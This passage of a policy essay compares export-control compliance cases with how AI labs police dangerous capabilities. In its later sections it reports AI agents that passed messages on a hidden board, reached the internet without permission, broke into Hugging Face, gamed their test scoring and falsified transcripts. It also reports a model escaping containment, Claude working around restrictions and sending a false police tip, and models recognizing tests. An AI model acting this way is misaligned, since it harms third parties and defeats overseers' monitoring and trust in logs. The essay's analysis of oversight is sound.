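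BIS then adjusts the figure for matters such as management's involvement and the firm's cooperation.

When Cadence settled in July 2025, the Justice Department, which handles willful violations, offered firms more. If a firm disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, prosecutors would presume that it should get a non-prosecution agreement and pay no fine, though it would normally still have to give up its gains. Aggravating factors could remove the presumption, and a firm that reported only to BIS didn't qualify. A firm's lawyers therefore had to work out early whether any employee had acted willfully, often before they had interviewed everyone.

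### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a firm would pay *D* if it disclosed, and *P* if it stayed silent and the government caught it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, disclosure is cheaper when:

*D* < *pP*, which means *p* > *D*/*P*

At the upper limits in the table, *D* is half of *P*, so disclosure saves money only if the government has a better than even chance of finding the violation. The government generally has five years to bring a civil case. A 10% chance of discovery each year becomes 41% over five years, and a 15% chance becomes 56%. A firm that expects a 10% chance each year would save money by staying silent, even if it regrets the sale and has already stopped.

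The discount on the fine is therefore a weak incentive to disclose where detection is poor. Disclosure becomes much more attractive if BIS in practice charges far less than the limit, or if someone at the firm faces prosecution. A firm that doesn't disclose also has to rely on everyone who knows about the violation to stay silent, including employees who may later leave on bad terms.

### GlobalFoundries and Cadence

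The best-known case of a chip company disclosing a violation and paying a small penalty is that of GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker based in New York State. Between February 2021 and October 2022, it sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, an Entity List company affiliated with SMIC. SJ Semiconductor was processing the wafers for one of GlobalFoundries' customers. GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error, made before SJ Semiconductor was listed, that had left the company out of the records its screening software checked.

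In November 2024, BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipments the firm had disclosed. The fine was about 3% of the shipments' value and 1.5% of the roughly $34 million maximum. If the firm would otherwise have been fined the full value of the shipments, disclosing them lowered its expected fine as long as the chance of being caught was above about 3%.

Cadence closed the university's account about five months before it received BIS's subpoena, and it could have disclosed during that time. According to Duffy and colleagues, it began its internal investigation only after the subpoena. Neither agency gave it credit for disclosure, but it got some credit for cooperating and fixing its program, which reduced the criminal fine by 20%, from about $90.6 million to $72.5 million.

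An early disclosure could have saved Cadence much more. Under the 2025 policies, BIS's starting fine would have been at most about $47.7 million. If Cadence had also escaped a criminal fine but forfeited the same $45.3 million, it would have paid at most about $93 million in total instead of $140.6 million. Duffy and colleagues think prosecutors would probably not have required a guilty plea either. I'm less sure, because prosecutors could treat it as aggravating that the customer was a military university linked to nuclear simulations and that employees had hidden it.

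The gap between Cadence and GlobalFoundries is too large for disclosure to explain by itself:

| Firm | Credit for disclosure | Value of sales | Total penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Exyte | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Cadence | No | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 310% |

GlobalFoundries made a clerical mistake, while Cadence's employees disguised a customer for years. Seagate further complicates the comparison because it insisted that its sales were lawful, yet its fine was only 27% of their value, a smaller share than Exyte paid after disclosing its violations. The published penalties probably understate the benefit of disclosing, since firms that disclose minor violations often get only a warning letter or hear nothing more, and those outcomes attract little attention.

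### What Nvidia had to report

When Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in 2025, it apparently did not see a need to report the decision to the government. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Nvidia had not given the government the date of the block. Stanciuc reports that in 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

The EAR probably did not require Nvidia to report Megaspeed. A seller can drop a customer without telling anyone, and BIS's disclosure policy is mainly for firms that think they have broken the rules themselves, which Nvidia denies. Megaspeed may not have been breaking them either. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented their computing power to Chinese companies, that was generally lawful in 2025. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule as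 closing that loophole. Nvidia may have had a duty to correct the chip count it gave US officials, which was 50,000 too low, but that depends on what it said and to whom.

A duty to report the block would have helped mainly by telling BIS that Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia's staff from opening crates in October. BIS was already investigating the company, so a report would have added little else. BIS could then have sent an inspector, or sent is-informed letters requiring the server makers to get a license before shipping. Megaspeed imported thousands more Nvidia chips the following month. US companies did not generally need a license to supply Megaspeed until BIS listed it about 13 months after the October visit (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

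Sellers also need information from the government. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Jensen Huang has defended Nvidia by saying it did not know about diversion, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company. Nvidia's defense is much weaker if those letters contained a clear warning, but if they only requested records, the government left Nvidia to guess why it was asking.

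A duty to report every refused customer would produce far too many reports. Analog Devices turned away about 5,000 actual and potential customers. If 100 firms did the same, BIS would receive half a million names, most of them probably those of honest customers. A broad duty could also make firms reluctant to block anyone formally, since they could avoid a report by letting an account become inactive.

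A narrower duty seems worthwhile, one that requires sellers of advanced AI chips to tell BIS within a few days when a buyer refuses an inspection, can't account for delivered machines or is cut off over suspected diversion. Because some reports will be wrong, BIS would also need a way to warn other sellers without publicly accusing the customer. Rules on AI incident reporting have to set a similar threshold for what must be reported.

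### Who found the violations

Disclosure policies work better when firms expect someone else to find the problem. The public record shows how some of the cases began:

| Case | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Exyte | The firm reported it |
| Cadence | The firm found it and kept quiet; BIS sent a subpoena five months later |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring, by the government's account |
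| TSMC and Sophgo | TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor |
| American chips in Russian weapons | Investigators examined the wreckage |
| Seagate | Seagate and its rivals took opposite positions in public |
| Applied Materials, Coastal PVA, Supermicro | Unclear |

Two of these ten cases began with a disclosure by the firm, and one began with government monitoring. The cases aren't a representative sample, so these proportions mean little. The teardown and the wreckage gave investigators evidence that neither the seller nor the buyer could alter. Firms can obtain such evidence too.

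BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million, slightly more than the price of three Johor orders, though Congress has increased its funding since. It had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer made three visits a week for 40 weeks, the region would get 120 checks a year across all controlled products. Sellers and smugglers both have reason to doubt that BIS will inspect a particular data center.

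Catching a suspicious buyer early doesn't necessarily stop sales to it. Commerce investigated Megaspeed for about two years before listing it. Investigators sometimes have good reason to wait, because a listing warns the suspect and can spoil a criminal case. Meanwhile, sellers who know nothing about the investigation may keep shipping.

### Did officials hold back the investigators?

Former officials say the problem went beyond a lack of staff, and one said that "cases died inside Commerce." In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his aides had obstructed investigations into the smuggling. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a passage saying that dozens of these investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025 and that frustrated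 Commerce investigators began passing cases to the FBI.

The New York Times reported that in August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents working on Megaspeed to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), the agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

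This sequence doesn't show that Nvidia caused the pause. Companies often contact agencies that are asking about their customers, and Teter had a plausible reason to find out what BIS knew. But when asked whether Huang might have wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

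Commerce and the Department of Justice defended their record in their joint statement. They credited the Megaspeed investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick and said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That count could be accurate even if dozens of other cases stalled, because it leaves out cases that officials never brought.

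The statement also claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, without explaining the comparison. That is hard to reconcile with the $300 million fine BIS imposed on Seagate under Biden in 2023, since eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The accounts of interference come largely from unnamed sources, some of whom may have lost a bureaucratic fight. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17, 2026.

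Even the possibility of interference makes disclosure harder for a compliance officer. A firm that reports a problem wants the agency to act on it and treat competitors the same way. If well-connected firms can slow an investigation, a careful firm that comes forward may pay a fine while a rival keeps selling.

### Settlements that hand the work back to the firm

After a firm violates export rules, BIS often relies on that firm to check itself. Cadence must complete two audits of its worldwide export program, covering the period through 2028, and tell BIS promptly about any violations it finds. It must also report to the Justice Department at least once a year for three years. According to DLA Piper, Cadence could lose its export licenses and other export privileges if it misses a payment or an audit.

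There are good practical reasons for these terms. BIS doesn't have the staff to search every Cadence account, while Cadence's employees know its systems and can start immediately. The firm that broke the law also pays for the work. An outside monitor, who reports to the government on the company's progress, can cost millions of dollars and may spend the first few months learning the business.

But an internal audit can repeat the original mistake, as an audit based on Applied Materials' checklist would have. The firm also has a reason to keep the audit narrow, because it must report what the audit finds. Even the auditor's independence can be unclear. DLA Piper calls the Cadence audits both "third-party" and "internal", and Duffy and colleagues call them simply internal.

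BIS could get much more from these audits without hiring many people. It could approve the auditor, choose the accounts at random and receive the findings at the same time as management. It could also require a few test orders, which are harder to pass with just a well-written manual. Reviewing the results would take some staff time, but far less than doing the audits itself.

Penalties are suspended for different reasons, so a reviewer has to read the conditions. Cadence's suspension kept it from paying twice, and Coastal PVA's reflected its limited ability to pay. Applied's suspended export ban is a real threat, but a new violation wouldn't by itself trigger it.

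A suspended ban that did depend on future conduct would deter firms more, as long as they believed BIS would impose it. They might doubt that BIS would ban a large chip company, because its customers and suppliers would suffer too. BIS could be more believable if it threatened a narrower ban, such as one on sales to a single country or on sales by the business unit that broke the rules.

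## How AI labs police dangerous capabilities

A firm that audits itself under a BIS settlement follows rules that BIS wrote, whereas AI labs check their own compliance and also write many of the rules. A safety framework is a published document in which a lab lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. The lab's own staff then decide whether a model has any of those capabilities.

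Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its Preparedness Framework, last issued in full in April 2025. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17.

### Deciding that a model is dangerous

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose directors, normally hear about the decision afterward. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that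 its models add little to the danger that other labs' models already pose.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful lab pauses, less careful ones will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

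The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, thinks it is better for a company to admit such limits than to leave in place promises it won't keep. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve ninefold a year on some scale would have to improve about 81-fold.

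In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Suppose models would improve only threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring that back to ninefold. The tools then contribute as much as everything else combined, but the model stays below the threshold.

Anthropic argues that a level trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also resolves a doubt in favor of the company the threshold would restrict. Applied Materials likewise resolved a doubt in its own favor when it decided that assembly in Korea made its machines foreign. Unlike Applied Materials, Anthropic publishes each change to its policy with a date and reasons, so outsiders can compare the revisions with its product releases. It issued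 five versions between February 24 and July 8.

The policy can also apply at an awkward time. Anthropic activated part of it shortly before its stock-market listing in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item that cites the Financial Times.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until the company judges that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks while the model is still in development.

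On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first it had built to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The finding obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, which is some evidence that its process can produce an unwelcome result. By then, OpenAI had said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

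Google DeepMind also makes these decisions internally. On its *Frontier safety* page, it promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and says the framework still depends on internal judgment. The analysis welcomes a higher security standard for misuse risks, which includes measures against insiders.

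### Checking customers and watching what they do

A lab can have millions of users, many of whom sign up online, so it can't investigate each one. Labs mostly apply filters to everyone and save identity checks for customers who want fewer restrictions, which concentrates due diligence where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthropic, for example, uses software called classifiers to screen for dangerous requests and answers, and exempts some trusted users. OpenAI began a similar program in February 2026 for security professionals, who often need help with work that would otherwise look like hacking.

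In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't sell, wherever those companies operate. The policy resembles BIS's suspended 50% Affiliates Rule and raises the same problem of finding out who owns each customer. Anthropic also sells access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may know less about some customers than these intermediaries do.

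Checking a customer's identity doesn't help if someone steals an honest customer's login. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. But many businesses, such as banks and hospitals, don't want an AI company to keep their data. Filters can still block a single dangerous request without storing it, but finding a pattern spread over several weeks generally requires records.

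Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, that keeps the records in customer-controlled cloud storage. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's strongest models, with no data retained. A reviewer should ask whether a dishonest customer could delete the records or refuse access to them, since Megaspeed controlled the crates Nvidia wanted to open.

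Labs also have to watch their own models, which increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated reviews of what its models have done inside the company, as well as tools that block some actions in advance. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which deserves little trust because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

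OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. Constantin reports that the expanded monitoring OpenAI announced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead. Inspections add a far smaller share to the price of AI servers. A lab short of computing power therefore has a strong reason to monitor less, and outsiders would find the change hard to notice.

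### Early signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal software service. On May 26, one of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviors in late May.

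On July 4, heavy activity by the agents crashed the service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so they repaired a security weakness without seeing that the agents were working together against the company's restrictions. Cadence's finance staff had made a similar mistake when they couldn't identify a customer and treated that as a credit problem.

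By July 8 the agents were back online and had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and from July 13 they also moved deeper into OpenAI's network. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access.

Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to its model on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. So the victim noticed the attack before the lab did, even though the lab was running the agents on its own computers.

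OpenAI is still reviewing why the early signs didn't lead to a stronger response. One remedy would be to halt automatically after any unauthorized internet access and have someone outside the research team decide when to resume. Under that rule, the team that noticed the behavior in May wouldn't have needed to understand its full importance or persuade anyone else of it.

Anthropic's policy gives employees a formal way to report that the company may be breaking its own rules. They can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the report is about that officer, must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update even on reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising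 safety concerns publicly.

On paper, this is better than what many of Cadence's employees had. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves models, interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out, so a mistaken reading of the policy could go unchallenged, as it did at Applied. Anthropic will commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review will assess "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

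### Who can stop the work

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow model development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. It paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

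A month later, another of OpenAI's controls failed. On September 20, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

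OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and trying to defeat them, but would not continue training the model involved. The quick, costly pause is good evidence that the company will stop work over a fairly contained incident, although OpenAI itself judged when it was safe to start again.

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting models. According to the company's *Control Room*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the system goes down. With this system, the September 20 run could have ended in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop it. The system would have made little difference in July, because nobody decided to stop the agents until they had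 been back online for 11 days.

Detecting a breach is therefore at least as important as a fast shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

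OpenAI wants these decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September the company wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new models can behave in ways that are hard to predict. A safety case at least gives critics specific claims to challenge, but only if they can read it before the work resumes.

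Anthropic has also stopped some of its own work. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei (2026) presented in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a voluntary step toward the rules he wants governments to adopt.

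| Decision | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the largest planned reinforcement learning run, August | OpenAI | The company's announcement |
| Pause the most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI, which also chose when to resume | The company's incident report |
| Suspend internet access in internal evaluations, October | Anthropic | The company's report; website owners could look for further visits |
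| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks, November | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Possibly outside evaluators working inside the company |

A delay is especially hard to verify, because outsiders don't know when the company would otherwise have started. It might have been waiting for chips or data anyway. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to get access similar to an employee's. If that access includes training schedules and computing logs, the evaluators could confirm whether the delay was real. They would also need permission to publish what they found.

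### Telling people outside the lab

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions Claude had taken in tests and in the company's own day-to-day use, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Some of these actions involved websites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

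One case shows why the company shouldn't be the only judge of that. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A more believable tip could have misdirected an investigation for those two months.

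OpenAI has had similar delays. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, but OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used developer keys they found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau, according to TechSpot. OpenAI now publishes reports on incidents like these, which is more than a firm normally has to do about its own export violations.

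In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisors to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted.

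METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, because many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

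METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but they matter for any program that relies on logs, because the model may have altered the record an inspector reads, much as an export inspector may be checking serial numbers on replica servers.

METR disclosed several limits on the investigation's independence. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or its handling of the early signs in May and the later attack on its own network. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged considering whether harsh treatment would discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and said this influenced some of its judgment calls in drafting the report.

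METR stands by its findings and says the report notes any important material that OpenAI removed. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did in mid-July, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem.

When METR posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted full editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked labs to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones.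 A lab that can choose its investigators and the dates they examine has a good deal of control over what they find.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law covering the largest AI developers. A developer may have to publish its safety plans, report incidents to officials or let officials inspect its models. Inspections give outsiders much more evidence than the other two, because only an inspection lets them look for something the developer has missed or left out.

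| Law | Status in December 2026 | Publish | Report | Submit to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | No general duty |
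| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Mainly a summary of training data | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Yes, regulators can test the model |

SB 53 applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

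Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to produce that behavior. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would evade their restrictions. The false police tip almost certainly would not qualify.

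The labs keep their legal commitments partly separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in documents other than its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently. A reviewer should check which document contains a promise, because a lab may be able to drop a voluntary one without breaking SB 53.

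New York's law will require developers to report faster, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, two and a half times the value of the free model access that METR used in its investigation. Fines of that size are unlikely to outweigh the revenue from releasing a leading model a few weeks earlier.

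The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The EU's strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and protect them from theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It requires a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

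The EU's AI Office can also demand documents and examine a model directly, including through its source code, or appoint independent experts to examine it. These examinations are the closest equivalent in the three laws to a BIS end-use check, but the office generally has to find the developer's documents insufficient first or be investigating a systemic risk. The power is also meant for models on the EU market, so it may be hard to use on a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

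Both American labs have asked for stronger rules. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. These proposals would probably burden smaller competitors too, but they would give outsiders access that the labs can't withdraw at will.

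U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill as introduced might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

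## Whether the export-control record is a fair guide to AI labs

The export cases make it tempting to distrust any AI lab that polices itself. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Technology firms with compliance programs missed large violations, even though the law threatened them with heavy penalties.
2. AI labs face weaker outside enforcement than those firms did.
3. Labs are under strong commercial pressure to release their models.
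4. Firms police themselves less well when outside enforcement is weak.
5. Dangerous AI capabilities are at least as hard to control as exports.

If all five are true, even an honest lab's self-governance deserves less trust than an exporter's compliance program, unless someone outside the lab checks it.

The export-control record supports the claim that compliance programs miss violations, most clearly in the Seagate and Applied Materials cases. But it gives no failure rate, so it justifies caution about AI labs but not a prediction that any particular lab will fail.

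In the United States, AI labs face weaker enforcement than exporters do. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, while a company that illegally exports $60 million of servers risks a fine of $120 million. The gap is smaller for labs that sell in the European Union, which can impose much larger fines than California and examine the labs' models.

Labs face strong commercial pressure to release models, because a lab that holds one back may lose customers to a competitor, much as Seagate's rivals lost Huawei's business. But labs can also be harmed by their own systems. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network, whereas a diverted chip rarely harms its seller directly. Labs therefore have a selfish reason to look for some dangers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused expensive work. That reason is weaker for harm that would fall mainly on strangers, such as a customer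 using a model to help make a weapon.

### Controlling a model and controlling a chip

A lab that hosts a model on its own computers has a large advantage over Nvidia, which couldn't open the crates it had sold to Megaspeed. The lab can log what customers ask, block a suspicious customer within minutes and improve a safeguard for everyone at once.

The lab also keeps an exact copy of the model it sold, so it can run a better test if someone invents one later. A chipmaker would first have to locate the chips it sold.

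Labs can also measure some of their controls much more precisely than exporters can. An exporter that runs 30 test orders learns its catch rate only to within about 20 percentage points. A lab can send 3,000 dangerous requests to its own filters in an afternoon. If the filters block 70%, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 68% and 72%. That result is weak evidence of how well the filters block requests that the testers didn't think of.

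These advantages disappear if a lab publishes a model's weights, its trained numerical values. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the lab can't recall it. Theft has the same effect. A buyer who diverts 20 of 200 servers must buy or steal more to add computing power, but a thief who takes one copy of the weights can make as many more as the available computers can run. An exporter's program can therefore do a lot of good even if it sometimes fails, but a lab's security has to prevent every theft.

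Labs also write many of their own thresholds. BIS could tell Applied Materials that it had misread a rule, but no agency was responsible for approving the change when Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research.

Even with a fixed threshold, measuring a model's capability is harder than classifying a chip. A chip's computing speed follows from its design, but testers can find out what a model can do only by having it attempt tasks, and it may fail because they used the wrong instructions or tools.

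Customers may lie to a lab and employees may hide problems, as happened to exporters. The biggest difference is that the model itself may also act against the lab's wishes. Unlike a server, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual, or alter the records that investigators read, as OpenAI's agents did.

So the premise about difficulty is too broad. A lab can probably control ordinary misuse of a hosted model better than a chipmaker can control resale, but it is in a worse position than the chipmaker when it has released a model's weights or when a model can hide its capabilities.

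### When other industries policed themselves

Researchers have studied other industries to test the premise that weak enforcement leads to weak self-policing. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a program that the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

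Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. But firms set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

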